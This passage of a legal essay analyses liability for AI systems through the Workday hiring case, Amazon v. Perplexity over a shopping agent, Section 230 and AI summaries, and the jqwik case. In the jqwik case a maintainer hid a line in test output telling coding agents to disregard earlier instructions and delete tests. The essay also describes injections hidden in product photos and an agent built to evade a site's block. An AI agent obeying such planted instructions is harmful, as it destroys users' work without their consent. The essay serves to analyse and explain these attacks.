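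*Miller* also rested on two reasons that do not fit Workday. The appeals court thought that Congress, having exempted small employers, could not have meant to burden individual employees, but Workday is a large company. The court also reasoned that employers control their supervisors closely enough that making the employer pay is enough to correct a supervisor's behavior, but Mobley did not allege that Workday's customers kept tight control over its tools.

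That second point leads to a harder objection, which is that Workday may not have been a legal agent at all. Under ordinary agency law, as Chang sets it out from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a legal agent acts on the principal's behalf and *subject to the principal's control*. Employers have only loose control over Workday's software, since they cannot inspect the rules it uses to rank people. Lin had treated that loose control as a reason to hold Workday liable.

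Chang replies that a principal must have the right to control its agent but need not use it. Employers can switch Workday's features off, reconfigure them, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. This answers part of the objection, but a hospital can also end its laundry contract or change the temperature of the wash, and nobody would call the laundry its legal agent. The power to overrule individual rejections is better evidence of agency, because it concerns a decision that belongs to the employer.

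Lin's order does not cite the *Restatement*. Its strongest support is the purpose of the statutes. At the hearing, she asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer who did not know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin concluded that Congress included legal agents in the definition to close this gap, and that otherwise companies could escape liability for hiring decisions by handing them to someone else or to AI.

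The example is persuasive for intentional discrimination, but Lin dismissed that claim because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. She let him proceed with claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing how its software works, so applicants could still sue the employer if the vendor were exempt. The better argument for holding the vendor liable for disparate impact is that its tools may have caused rejections at hundreds of employers, and that it can change them.

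Lin stretched the word "agent" somewhat beyond its textbook meaning, but she gave a rule and a reason for it, as Brewer asked of anyone using a legal analogy. The rule depends on statutes that mention "any agent" of an employer, so if an AI agent deleted a bakery's invoices, the rule would not make the AI's vendor the bookkeeper's legal agent in a negligence suit.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported Mobley in 2024. According to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, the EEOC argued that a software vendor is a legal agent if the employer has given it significant authority to act on the employer's behalf. Bloomberg Law reports in *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency* that Workday replied that nothing in the commission's guidance had provided for a software provider's liability in such a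 case. The guidance did warn employers that they might be liable for their vendors' actions, but that is a separate question from whether vendors are liable themselves. The EEOC withdrew the guidance in January 2025. Chang argues that the withdrawal does not undermine the theory, because Lin had based it on the statutes and earlier cases.

### What is still undecided in the Workday case

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. The July 2024 order therefore established that a vendor like the one Mobley described can be liable. Mobley still has to prove that Workday is such a vendor.

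In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim, so other applicants over forty could be notified and join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* quotes her finding that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. Workday had disclosed a figure of about 1.1 billion applications for the period, which Chang describes as processed and Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, describes as rejected.

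Workday has since tried several times to narrow the case. In January 2026 it argued that the age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts in other regions had agreed with this. Lin rejected the argument in March. She also dismissed some claims under California law but let the plaintiffs, now four, try again. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the March order did little and the case carries on.

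Lin let the revised California claims proceed in June 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday argued that its liability as a legal agent depended on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that a legal agent is directly liable for what it does itself on the employer's behalf. In July, Law360 reports, she refused to let Workday appeal the dispute over the age law to the Ninth Circuit before the case ended.

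Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings dated November 10, 2026, the latest in the case. In one, Workday opposes the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. In the other, it asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was a legal agent.

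Workday also points to the applicants' own statements, which report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens an inference Lin drew in 2024, when she treated Workday's platform as the common factor in Mobley's hundred-odd failed applications. If many of the rejections came from employers that never used the disputed features, the platform may have been common to them only because so many employers use it. The features could still have made a difference. People who got the job have little reason to join the suit, so the applicants' statements could look the same even if the rejection rates differed.

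| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a screening vendor be liable as an employer's legal agent? | Yes, according to Lin; the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on it |
| Was Workday in fact its customers' legal agent? | Undecided |
| Is Workday an employment agency? | No; Lin dismissed this theory in 2024 |
| Did Workday discriminate on purpose? | Lin dismissed the claim in 2024, but Mobley may try to restore it if evidence emerges |
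| Did the software disproportionately screen out protected groups? | Undecided |
| Can applicants sue together? | Preliminarily yes for the federal age claim; hearing on both November filings on March 9, 2027 |

### The same relation, used in opposite directions

Air Canada, the deployer, referred to its representatives to deny responsibility for what one of them had told a customer. Mobley used the idea of acting for someone else to sue the vendor instead of the deployers, which were employers. His success did not help the employers. Lin relied on a Supreme Court remark that employers cannot avoid their responsibilities by delegating them, and Sellers quotes a lawyer's warning that the EEOC will hold employers liable for their vendors' mistakes. Mobley did not sue the employers, and no court has excused them.

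The legal-agent theory therefore works like the separate rating scales in Joo's second study, where blaming one party more does not require blaming another less. Chang points out that vendors and employers can still decide by contract which of them finally pays.

Neither court's comparison would have settled the other case. Applicants reach Workday's platform through the employer's website. Rivers's reasoning would correctly make the employer responsible for a rejection issued there, but it gives no reason to consider whether the company that built the screening tool is also responsible. Moffatt had no need to pursue the chatbot's developer, which the decision does not mention, because the airline could easily pay the $812.02.

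The two cases also differ in how much they involve blame. Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless, which is a judgment of fault. A court could find Workday liable for disparate impact without proof that anyone meant to discriminate or had been careless, so Workday could lose without a court deciding that it was to blame.

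## Amazon against Perplexity: is a shopping agent the customer or a third party?

The applicants who sued Workday argued that it had acted for the employers who rejected them. In another California case, Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, argued that it had hardly acted at all. Its web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued to keep the Assistant out of its store, and the judges had to decide whether the visitor was the customer or Perplexity. At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to Brittain, in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*.

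### What the Assistant did in the store

Perplexity had already tried shopping on Amazon in November 2024, when its Buy with Pro feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba described the feature in a letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). Perplexity was plainly a third party in these purchases, and customers who wanted to return something had to deal with an account that wasn't theirs. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

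With Comet, the customer uses her own account. Suppose she asks the Assistant for a box of printer paper. The browser, which runs on her computer, loads a page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which product to click. The Assistant clicks, the browser loads the next page, and the cycle repeats until the Assistant places the order. Perplexity's servers direct every step but never contact Amazon's servers directly, according to the law firm WSGR's summary of the court's description.

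Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet's string named Google Chrome, so Amazon could not use it to tell the Assistant from a person shopping in Chrome. Kaba writes that Amazon detected the Assistant anyway in early August 2025 and blocked it, and that Perplexity released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that Chrome's string also contains the names Mozilla and Safari, because some websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognize. That could explain why Comet used Chrome's name, but not why Perplexity changed Comet so soon after the block, if Kaba's account is right.

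Amazon alleged that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option and didn't let customers add an item to an existing delivery. It also said that criminals could hijack the Assistant with a prompt injection and steal customers' data, and that its own staff had spent time tracing the Assistant and building defenses against it. Perplexity thought Amazon's real motive was money, since AI agents, in a phrase Brittain quotes, "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's pages.

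In early November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses.

### An assistant, a browser, a burglar and a delivery app

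Perplexity answered Amazon's letter with a blog post, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), that accused large companies of using legal threats to block innovation. The post presented the Assistant as the customer's own helper, with the same permissions as the customer. In court, Perplexity also made a more modest comparison, likening the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and payment details at checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

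These comparisons are hard to reconcile because a personal assistant chooses between products, while Safari only fills in what the customer typed earlier. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

Amazon also used two comparisons. In its complaint, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". In a public statement, it compared Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part. The burglar comparison leaves out the customer's invitation to the Assistant. The delivery app comparison accounts for it, because a delivery app has the diner's permission and,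 in Amazon's view, also needs the restaurant's.

If the Assistant orders twelve boxes of paper instead of one, or a criminal uses it to steal the customer's card number, the comparisons lead to different answers about who is responsible.

| Question | Customer's assistant | Browser feature | Outside business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permission does it need? | The customer's | The customer's | The customer's and the store's |
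| Who answers for the extra boxes? | The customer to the store, then the assistant to the customer | The customer, unless the feature was faulty | The business |
| Who answers for the stolen card number? | The assistant, if careless | The vendor, if the feature was unsafe | The business, if careless |

Perplexity's assistant comparison doesn't settle who repays the customer for the extra boxes, since software can't. If Perplexity takes the assistant's place, it becomes the customer's legal agent and owes her loyalty and care. Its terms fit that role badly. According to Kaba, who was writing for the other side, they give Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for data security.

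Amazon's comparison of Perplexity to go-betweens such as delivery apps and travel sites doesn't establish that Perplexity has to respect a refusal, because those companies do so when a contract or a law makes them. Since 2021, a California law has required delivery apps to get a restaurant's agreement, after several apps had listed restaurants without asking. Airlines have had similar fights with travel sites. Ryanair sued Booking.com under the CFAA for selling its flights without permission and won a jury verdict in 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved enough loss.

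Amazon's demand that the Assistant identify itself is also unusual. People have long been allowed to buy things through an intermediary who keeps the buyer's name secret, as when a developer sends someone to buy land so that the sellers won't raise their prices. Amazon, by contrast, knew the customer's name but not that an AI agent was doing the shopping. Its better argument is that if a store knows which orders come from AI agents, it can check them for fraud, and investigators can later work out whether a customer or an AI agent ordered the twelve boxes.

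### Amazon wins in March and loses in August

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a case is decided. According to a summary on Mondaq, she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorization, and she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept using the site after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users consent to it.

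The judges in *Power Ventures* used the analogy of a person who lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box, only for the friend to arrive at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban the friend from the building whatever the owner of the box says, so he needs permission from both the owner and the bank. At the June 11 hearing in the Perplexity case, Tung similarly described the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

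Chesney had barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. But she delayed the order for seven days (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*), and by March 17 the Ninth Circuit had suspended it, so Perplexity seems never to have had to obey it. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) accurately says that the order "would have" barred the Assistant, although some other accounts say the ban was in force.

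On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges, including Tung, set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, found that only the customer's browser had accessed Amazon's computers, not Perplexity's own computers. He then considered whether Perplexity had accessed them through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes Smith's conclusion that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the customer was using the tool, the customer had accessed Amazon.

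Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle whose tool it is. The customer starts it, but Perplexity's servers determine each click, much as a taxi passenger chooses the destination but does not drive. Smith answered that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. He could set *Power Ventures* aside because most of that decision concerned permission, not who had done the accessing. Amazon's ban on Perplexity doesn't matter if Perplexity never entered the servers.

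The stronger reason for the ruling is that the CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts read real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favor. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) describes the judges' worry that, on Amazon's reading, customers could be prosecuted for helping Perplexity gain access. Congress probably did not want ordinary shoppers to face that risk. The digital rights group EFF, whose brief the judges relied on for their technical description, welcomed the decision partly because it protects developers who build tools for using websites in new ways.

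Because the ruling depends on which computer contacts Amazon, the same purchase could be treated differently if the browser ran on Perplexity's servers. JOLT Digest notes that AI agents increasingly run on their providers' computers. The customer's request, the twelve boxes and Perplexity's share in choosing them would not change, so the browser's location is a poor guide to who is at fault for what happened, though it may be a workable test of who entered a computer.

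Amazon also argued that bad shopping trips with the Assistant would damage Amazon's reputation, but the judges thought customers would hold the Assistant responsible because they had chosen to use it, SCC Online reports. Amazon had given the judges little evidence either way. Carro and Lagnado's bank experiments offer some support for the judges' view, since people who read that an AI had chosen to commit a crime blamed the AI more than its user. But participants weren't asked whether they blamed the bank. A customer who receives unwanted boxes has to return them to Amazon, and may well be annoyed with Amazon if that is difficult.

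### What Amazon can still argue

The August ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which covers carelessness and other civil wrongs. WSGR lists several other possible claims, including interference with Amazon's property and with its business relationships. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. So the ruling spared customers the risk of prosecution, but they are still the people Amazon could most easily accuse of breaking a contract. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, asks what other claims Amazon might bring against customers.

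Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. MLex (2026) quotes its argument that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue AI agents. If Amazon won control over which agents may use its site, a customer harmed by an agent it had admitted could quote this argument against it, as evidence that Amazon should have prevented the harm.

The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon, and Amazon can prove it, the ruling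 will lose its factual basis, because the judges limited their decision to the evidence they had been given.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon repeated the comparison with delivery apps and travel agencies, but the message was based on the customer's agreement with Amazon. A customer can break that agreement even if Perplexity and Meta never agreed to anything.

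### Buying for someone and carrying their words

"Go-between" can mean someone who acts for another person or someone who carries that person's words. A broker who bids for a client at an auction is a legal agent. If he wins, the client owes the price, and if he bids carelessly, he may be liable to the client. A courier who delivers a sealed letter decides nothing about its contents. American law has traditionally been more lenient toward people who only pass on a libel, such as newsagents, than toward those who write or publish it. It holds them liable only if they knew or had reason to know what they were distributing.

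Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, gives online services much stronger protection. A service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a restaurant owner sues a review site over a false review, the site can usually have the case dismissed, even if it refused to remove the review after the owner complained, and the owner has to sue the reviewer instead. But the protection does not cover information that the service is responsible for creating or developing, even in part.

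Lawyers disagree about whether what an AI writes is someone else's information. Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should cover it, because the AI draws on text that other people wrote and answers users' requests. Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?*, published the same year, that Section 230 does not cover it, because the software composes new sentences. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, agree with Volokh. At a 2023 hearing, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that AI can generate content that goes beyond choosing or digesting what others have written, and that such content would not be protected.

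Two disputes over Google's search results show why the wording matters. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search for his name showed the words "indecency with a child" directly before it. The words came from a different case listed on the same page of court decisions, and Google's automatic excerpt had joined the two. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Google, because another website had supplied the text and Google had only shortened and displayed it.

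Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. The company says the summary stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. He had sued several solar lenders, but not Wolf River. The summary linked to pages about the real lawsuit, and Wolf River says none of them contained the accusation. It claims customers cancelled contracts as a result and is seeking more than $100 million. The parties first fought over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. At the end of 2025, no judge had decided whether Section 230 protects the summary.

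If Google is a carrier here, the blame should fall on whoever wrote the false statement. Wolf River says nobody did, because the reporters and officials whose pages Google linked to had written accurately about other companies. In Gentner's terms, the carrier comparison requires a sender, and this dispute has none. If Wolf River had to sue the publishers of those pages instead, it would have no one to blame, even though Google built the system that produced the sentence and can correct it. To hold Google liable, Wolf River would still have to prove that the statement was defamatory and that Google was at fault, which for a private company usually means showing at least carelessness.

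### Where the go-between comparison fails

The comparison holds best when an AI repeats a claim that is already on a page. If a newspaper had falsely reported that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and Google's summary had repeated this in slightly different words, most of the blame would belong to the newspaper, because rewording alone changes little if the meaning stays the same. A court might still decide that Google had helped create the new sentence. That would be a reason to deny Google immunity, but it wouldn't excuse the newspaper.

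Choosing what to repeat can matter more than rewording it. In May 2024, a Google AI Overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice apparently came from a joke posted on the discussion site Reddit eleven years earlier. If Google is compared to a carrier, the joke's author is available to blame. But blaming him would have been unfair, even if someone had eaten the glue, because he was writing for people who would see that he was joking, and Google's system picked his comment from millions and presented it as cooking advice.

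The carrier comparison fails when an AI agent acts, because Section 230 deals with responsibility for information, and ordering twelve boxes of paper is a purchase. A broker is a closer match for the Assistant, since both choose and buy for a client. But a broker can be sued for a careless purchase and the Assistant can't, so someone else has to take on that responsibility. Almost every American state has adopted a model law on electronic contracts whose official comments, from 1999, describe an "electronic agent" as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. A store can therefore usually treat the order as the customer's. This leaves open whether the Assistant's vendor should compensate her because its software misread a plain request.

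An attack through a product listing would involve both kinds of go-between. Educated Guesswork notes that someone could hide instructions to AI agents in a product photo on Amazon's own site. Suppose a seller does this and the Assistant buys his overpriced paper. The seller is the content author and deserves most of the blame. Amazon displayed the photo but did not create it, and could argue that Section 230 protects it as a carrier. Perplexity's system did something no carrier does, because it mistook the seller's instructions for the customer's wishes and spent her money on them.

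## The jqwik case: a software author's hidden instruction to coding agents

In May 2026, a German programmer, Johannes Link, hid an instruction to AI agents in jqwik, his free library for testing Java programs. Link objected to coding agents, which are AI agents that write and edit software, and the instruction was to delete jqwik tests and code. Programmers then argued about who would be to blame if an agent obeyed.

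### What Link released and what he disclosed

Most software tests check single examples, such as whether a program sorts 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. With the testing library jqwik, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every list, such as that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, and the library tries the rule on many lists it generates. Programmers write these tests themselves and keep them with the rest of their code. The library runs the tests and prints a report. A coding agent fixing a faulty program usually runs the tests and reads the report, so it is likely to see whatever a testing library prints.

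On May 25, Link released version 1.10.0, which printed an extra line with an instruction to disregard earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. He hid the line from people watching the tests run on a screen, but programs could still read it. The security company Snyk points out in *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) that the project's own maintainer had written the line and released it through the usual channel, without any break-in.

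Accounts differ on how much warning Link gave. Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* calls the change undocumented. IT Question Answer's *Java Developer Weaponizes Hidden Bot Instructions to Protect Open-Source Project*, which credits The Register, reports that the project's homepage and release notes had clearly told coding agents to stay away. A complaint quoted on the technology site OSnews largely reconciles the two accounts. According to the complaint, the release notes "strongly discouraged" using jqwik with coding agents but didn't describe the line or its instruction.

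On May 27, a Java developer named Ramon Batllet noticed the line in a log after a routine automatic update and reported it on the project's GitHub page. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had flagged the line on the first test run, refused to act on it and traced it to jqwik, according to Snyk. Batllet accepted that Link could keep AI agents away from his software, or test whether they respected his terms. He objected to a destructive order that had no opt-out and didn't ask the agent to warn its user first. If a less robust agent obeyed, Batllet wrote, the harm would fall on the person whose work it deleted and not on the agent, "which has no interests of its own".

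Link then put the line's full wording in the release notes. On GitHub he invited his critics to sue him for his "openly communicated resistance". He later told Ars Technica that he was receiving threats and would say nothing more until he had consulted a lawyer.

By May 29 he had released version 1.10.1 and was advising people to stop using 1.10.0. Under the new version's instruction, quoted in Gizmodo's *Dev Says He's Getting Threats After Leaving a Booby Trap*, AI agents must not use the library and should ignore its test results. Hiding the instruction became optional. Snyk calls the new instruction non-destructive. It deletes nothing, but an agent that ignored a failing test could leave a fault in a program that people rely on.

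### Whether anyone lost work

Link published a defense, *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), on his blog on June 9. He wrote that the line "was never meant to work verbatim in the wild" and that there was no evidence it ever had. Snyk had reached a similar conclusion a week earlier about whether the line worked: "Mostly no, from what's been reported".

IT Question Answer gives the opposite account, in which a wave of developers found their jqwik tests wiped, but it names no victim or project. The title of one complaint on jqwik's GitHub page claimed that malware had destroyed months of work. Programmers who discussed it were skeptical because developers normally keep earlier versions of their code, and one called the post a fake. Gizmodo also overstates the danger when it describes an app that deletes any project in which it detects an AI agent. Version 1.10.0 printed the same line for everyone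 and did not detect agents or delete anything.

Nobody has confirmed a loss, and the one agent whose reaction Snyk describes refused to follow the instruction. Losses may have gone unreported, because an agent that obeyed might have left its user with missing tests and no clear record of why. One programmer reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also ignored the line, and thought that the small models people run on their own computers would be more likely to obey. If so, Link's instruction mostly endangered people who avoid the large AI companies he objects to.

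People were therefore arguing about a risk Link had created. In the path model of Malle and colleagues, blame starts when someone violates a norm, and planting a destructive order can violate one even if nobody follows it. But when no harm has happened, there is more room for comparisons, because people can't count a victim's losses or check a log of what the agent did.

### The comparisons people made

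Several critics called the line malware. On the discussion site Lemmy, a commenter named FauxLiving compared it to code that downloads a rootkit, a program that gives an intruder control of a computer, and argued that an author is still responsible even if his victims could have read the source code. An OSnews reader compared the line to the backdoor someone slipped into XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. These comparisons put all the blame on Link. He did address a destructive order to software running on other people's computers, but the comparisons leave out that the order, unlike a rootkit, needed an AI agent to follow it.

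Others thought the sentence was harmless in itself, because jqwik only printed it and the agent would have done any deleting. One programmer compared it to the joke emails of the early 2000s that claimed to be a virus and asked readers to forward them to everyone they knew and then erase their own hard drives. On this view, the blame belongs to the vendor, whose product treats a stranger's sentence as an order, or to the model. The comparison overlooks that people who received the emails knew they were a joke, while Link was writing for coding agents that might follow his instruction.

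Thom Holwerda, who wrote the OSnews report, argued that people who let an AI build a stranger's code into their work without knowing what the code does have only themselves to blame if it causes trouble. This argument has some force for a programmer who chose jqwik and ignored the release notes. It is much weaker for someone whose program uses jqwik through another library, and who may never have heard of Link. Holwerda also said little about the vendor, which decided how readily the agent would delete files.

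A programmer suggested that if an employee read such a message and wiped the project, the company would retrain or dismiss the employee and wouldn't call the message malware. The comparison is fair when a company has deployed an agent without supervision. But it has the same problem as the employee comparison in the example of the bakery's bookkeeper, because a user can stop using a coding agent but usually can't retrain it.

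Calling the instruction a booby trap, as Gizmodo's headline did, directs attention to the person who set it, but it can also make the victim look like a trespasser. jqwik's users were not trespassing, because Link distributed the library under the Eclipse Public License, an open-source license that lets anyone use the software. Several OSnews readers noted that the license made no exception for AI. Another reader defended Link by comparing the deletion to repossession. The comparison would fit if the agent removed only jqwik itself, but the tests belonged to the people who wrote them, and repossessing a car doesn't entitle a lender to destroy the belongings inside.

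Snyk uses the word "protestware" for software that its author has altered to make a political point. In 2022, the author of two popular JavaScript packages made them run in endless loops, and another package began overwriting files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Other packages that year only displayed messages against the war in Ukraine. Link's software also displayed a message, but it was an instruction for an AI agent to do the kind of damage that the file-overwriting package did directly.

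Calling the hidden instruction a protest shifts blame towards the companies that provoked it. In an essay that Ars Technica quotes, Link had objected to generative AI's energy use, its electronic waste, the misinformation it spreads and its handling of intellectual property. In the path model, good reasons reduce blame for an intentional act, and some readers will share Link's. But the word "protest" leaves out Batllet's point about who would be harmed. If an agent had obeyed, some programmer would have lost her tests without any loss to the AI company.

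In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair*, Link explains that he wanted to tell people who use coding agents, "Not everybody approves of what you do". Because he had hidden the instruction from them, they were most likely to get this message if their agent refused the instruction and reported it, as Batllet's did. Someone whose agent quietly obeyed might have lost part of their project without getting the message.

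Link also calls the line "an act of self-defence". This makes the user, or the AI industry behind her, the aggressor. It would probably fail as a legal defense, because self-defense generally requires an unlawful attack that is happening or about to happen and a response aimed at the attacker. A programmer who runs jqwik with a coding agent is using software in a way its license allowed. Deleting her tests wouldn't stop anyone from training a model on Link's code or reduce the electricity that data centers use.

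### Spring guns, baited traps and warnings

Courts have long dealt with traps, mostly spring guns, which are firearms rigged to go off when someone touches a wire or opens a door. In the English case *Bird v. Holbrook* (1828), Holbrook set a spring gun in his walled garden after thieves stole tulips from it. He put up no notice because he wanted to catch the culprit. A nineteen-year-old who climbed the wall to fetch a neighbor's stray peahen was shot in the leg. The court held Holbrook liable, and the missing notice was central to its reasoning. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), another English court had ruled against a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in the wood he entered.

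*Katko v. Briney* (1971) concerned a couple who, after repeated break-ins at an empty farmhouse, fixed a shotgun to a bed and aimed it at the bedroom door. There were "No trespassing" signs outside, but nothing mentioned the gun. Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and jars, and the shot badly injured his leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his $30,000 award, even though he was a thief, because people may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure merely to protect property.

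Jqwik's original release notes resemble the signs at the farmhouse. They told users that AI agents were unwelcome, but not what would happen to an agent that used the library anyway. The revised notes are closer to the notice in *Ilott*, and a programmer who read them and still ran version 1.10.0 with a careless agent would have a weaker complaint. But the revised notes could help Link only against people who saw them, and an automatic update can install a new version without anyone opening the release notes.

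The comparison has a serious limit, since a spring gun can kill or maim a person, while deleting a test causes no physical injury. *Townsend v. Wathen* (1808) is less famous but fits better, because it concerned harm to dogs, which were property. The defendant had set traps on his land, baited with strong-smelling meat, close enough to his neighbor's land to lure the neighbor's dogs. The court made him pay damages. Lord Ellenborough saw no difference between drawing a dog into a trap by an instinct it cannot resist and putting it there by hand.

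This is very close to prompt injection, where the bait works on the agent's training to follow instructions. In court, it would matter whether the agent could ignore the bait, as Claude Code did with the line and a dog can't with meat. The more reliably agents resist such instructions, the less an author's conduct resembles putting the dog in the trap by hand, and the more a court would want to know why one agent obeyed.

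The license is unlikely to protect an author who intended harm. Defenders of Link quoted the license's clauses excluding warranties and liability, but these apply only as far as the law permits. American courts generally refuse to let such clauses excuse intentional wrongdoing, and under the German Civil Code, people can't exclude liability for intentional harm in advance.

### The innocent agent and the author's intention

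Under the innocent-agent rule in criminal law, a person who uses someone without guilt to carry out a crime is treated as having committed it themselves. In the English case of *R v. Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. While the nurse was out, her five-year-old son gave the baby a dose, and the baby died. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she had never asked the boy to do anything.

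An author who plants a destructive line and hopes that some AI agent will obey it is in a similar position. He needn't know which agent will read the line or whose files it will delete. The rule covers innocent *persons*, and an AI agent isn't one, but this makes little difference to the author. The agent is then a tool he used, as a burglar might use a ladder he found in the victim's garden, and the blame falls on him whether the agent is compared to a tool or a go-between.

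The rule doesn't settle whether anyone else was careless. In *R v. Michael*, it is fair to ask whether a nurse should leave a bottle of medicine where a five-year-old can reach it. Carelessness by the nurse wouldn't reduce the mother's guilt, nor does her guilt show that the nurse was careful. The same reasoning applies to the software author and the vendor of the coding agent.

All this assumes that Link wanted the deletion, which he denies. The wording of the line and its concealment count against him, since an author who only wanted to be noticed could have asked the agent to stop and tell its user, as Batllet suggested. In his favor, he published the source code openly, and he may have believed that no agent would obey such a crude order. If a court believed him, the other branch of the path model would apply, where people ask whether he should and could have prevented the harm. He could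 have, by leaving the line out. He could still be blamed for risking other people's work, but less than someone who hoped to destroy it.

The author's intention makes less difference under the rule on remoteness. Courts often refuse compensation for a harm that was too unlikely or too loosely connected to the wrong, but they rarely do so when the wrongdoer intended the harm. A man who throws a stone to break a window has to pay if he hits it, even if he was almost certain to miss. An author who wanted agents to delete tests therefore couldn't avoid liability by showing that most agents would have refused. But even a careless author would have trouble calling the loss of the tests unforeseeable, because he wrote an instruction to delete them.

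The difference would matter if an agent went beyond the instruction, for example by erasing a customer database along with the tests, because courts tend to hold deliberate wrongdoers liable for a wider range of consequences than careless ones. One programmer joked that an agent might take "all jqwik code" literally, break into Link's own account and delete the original code.

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argued that some prompt injections violate the CFAA, the American anti-hacking law on which Amazon relied. He had in mind users who talk a chatbot into producing forbidden content, such as malicious code. The Supreme Court has compared authorization under the CFAA to gates that are either up or down, and Kilovaty argued that a user who gets around a chatbot's restrictions has passed a closed gate. Link, by contrast, didn't enter anyone's computer in this sense,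 since users downloaded jqwik themselves.

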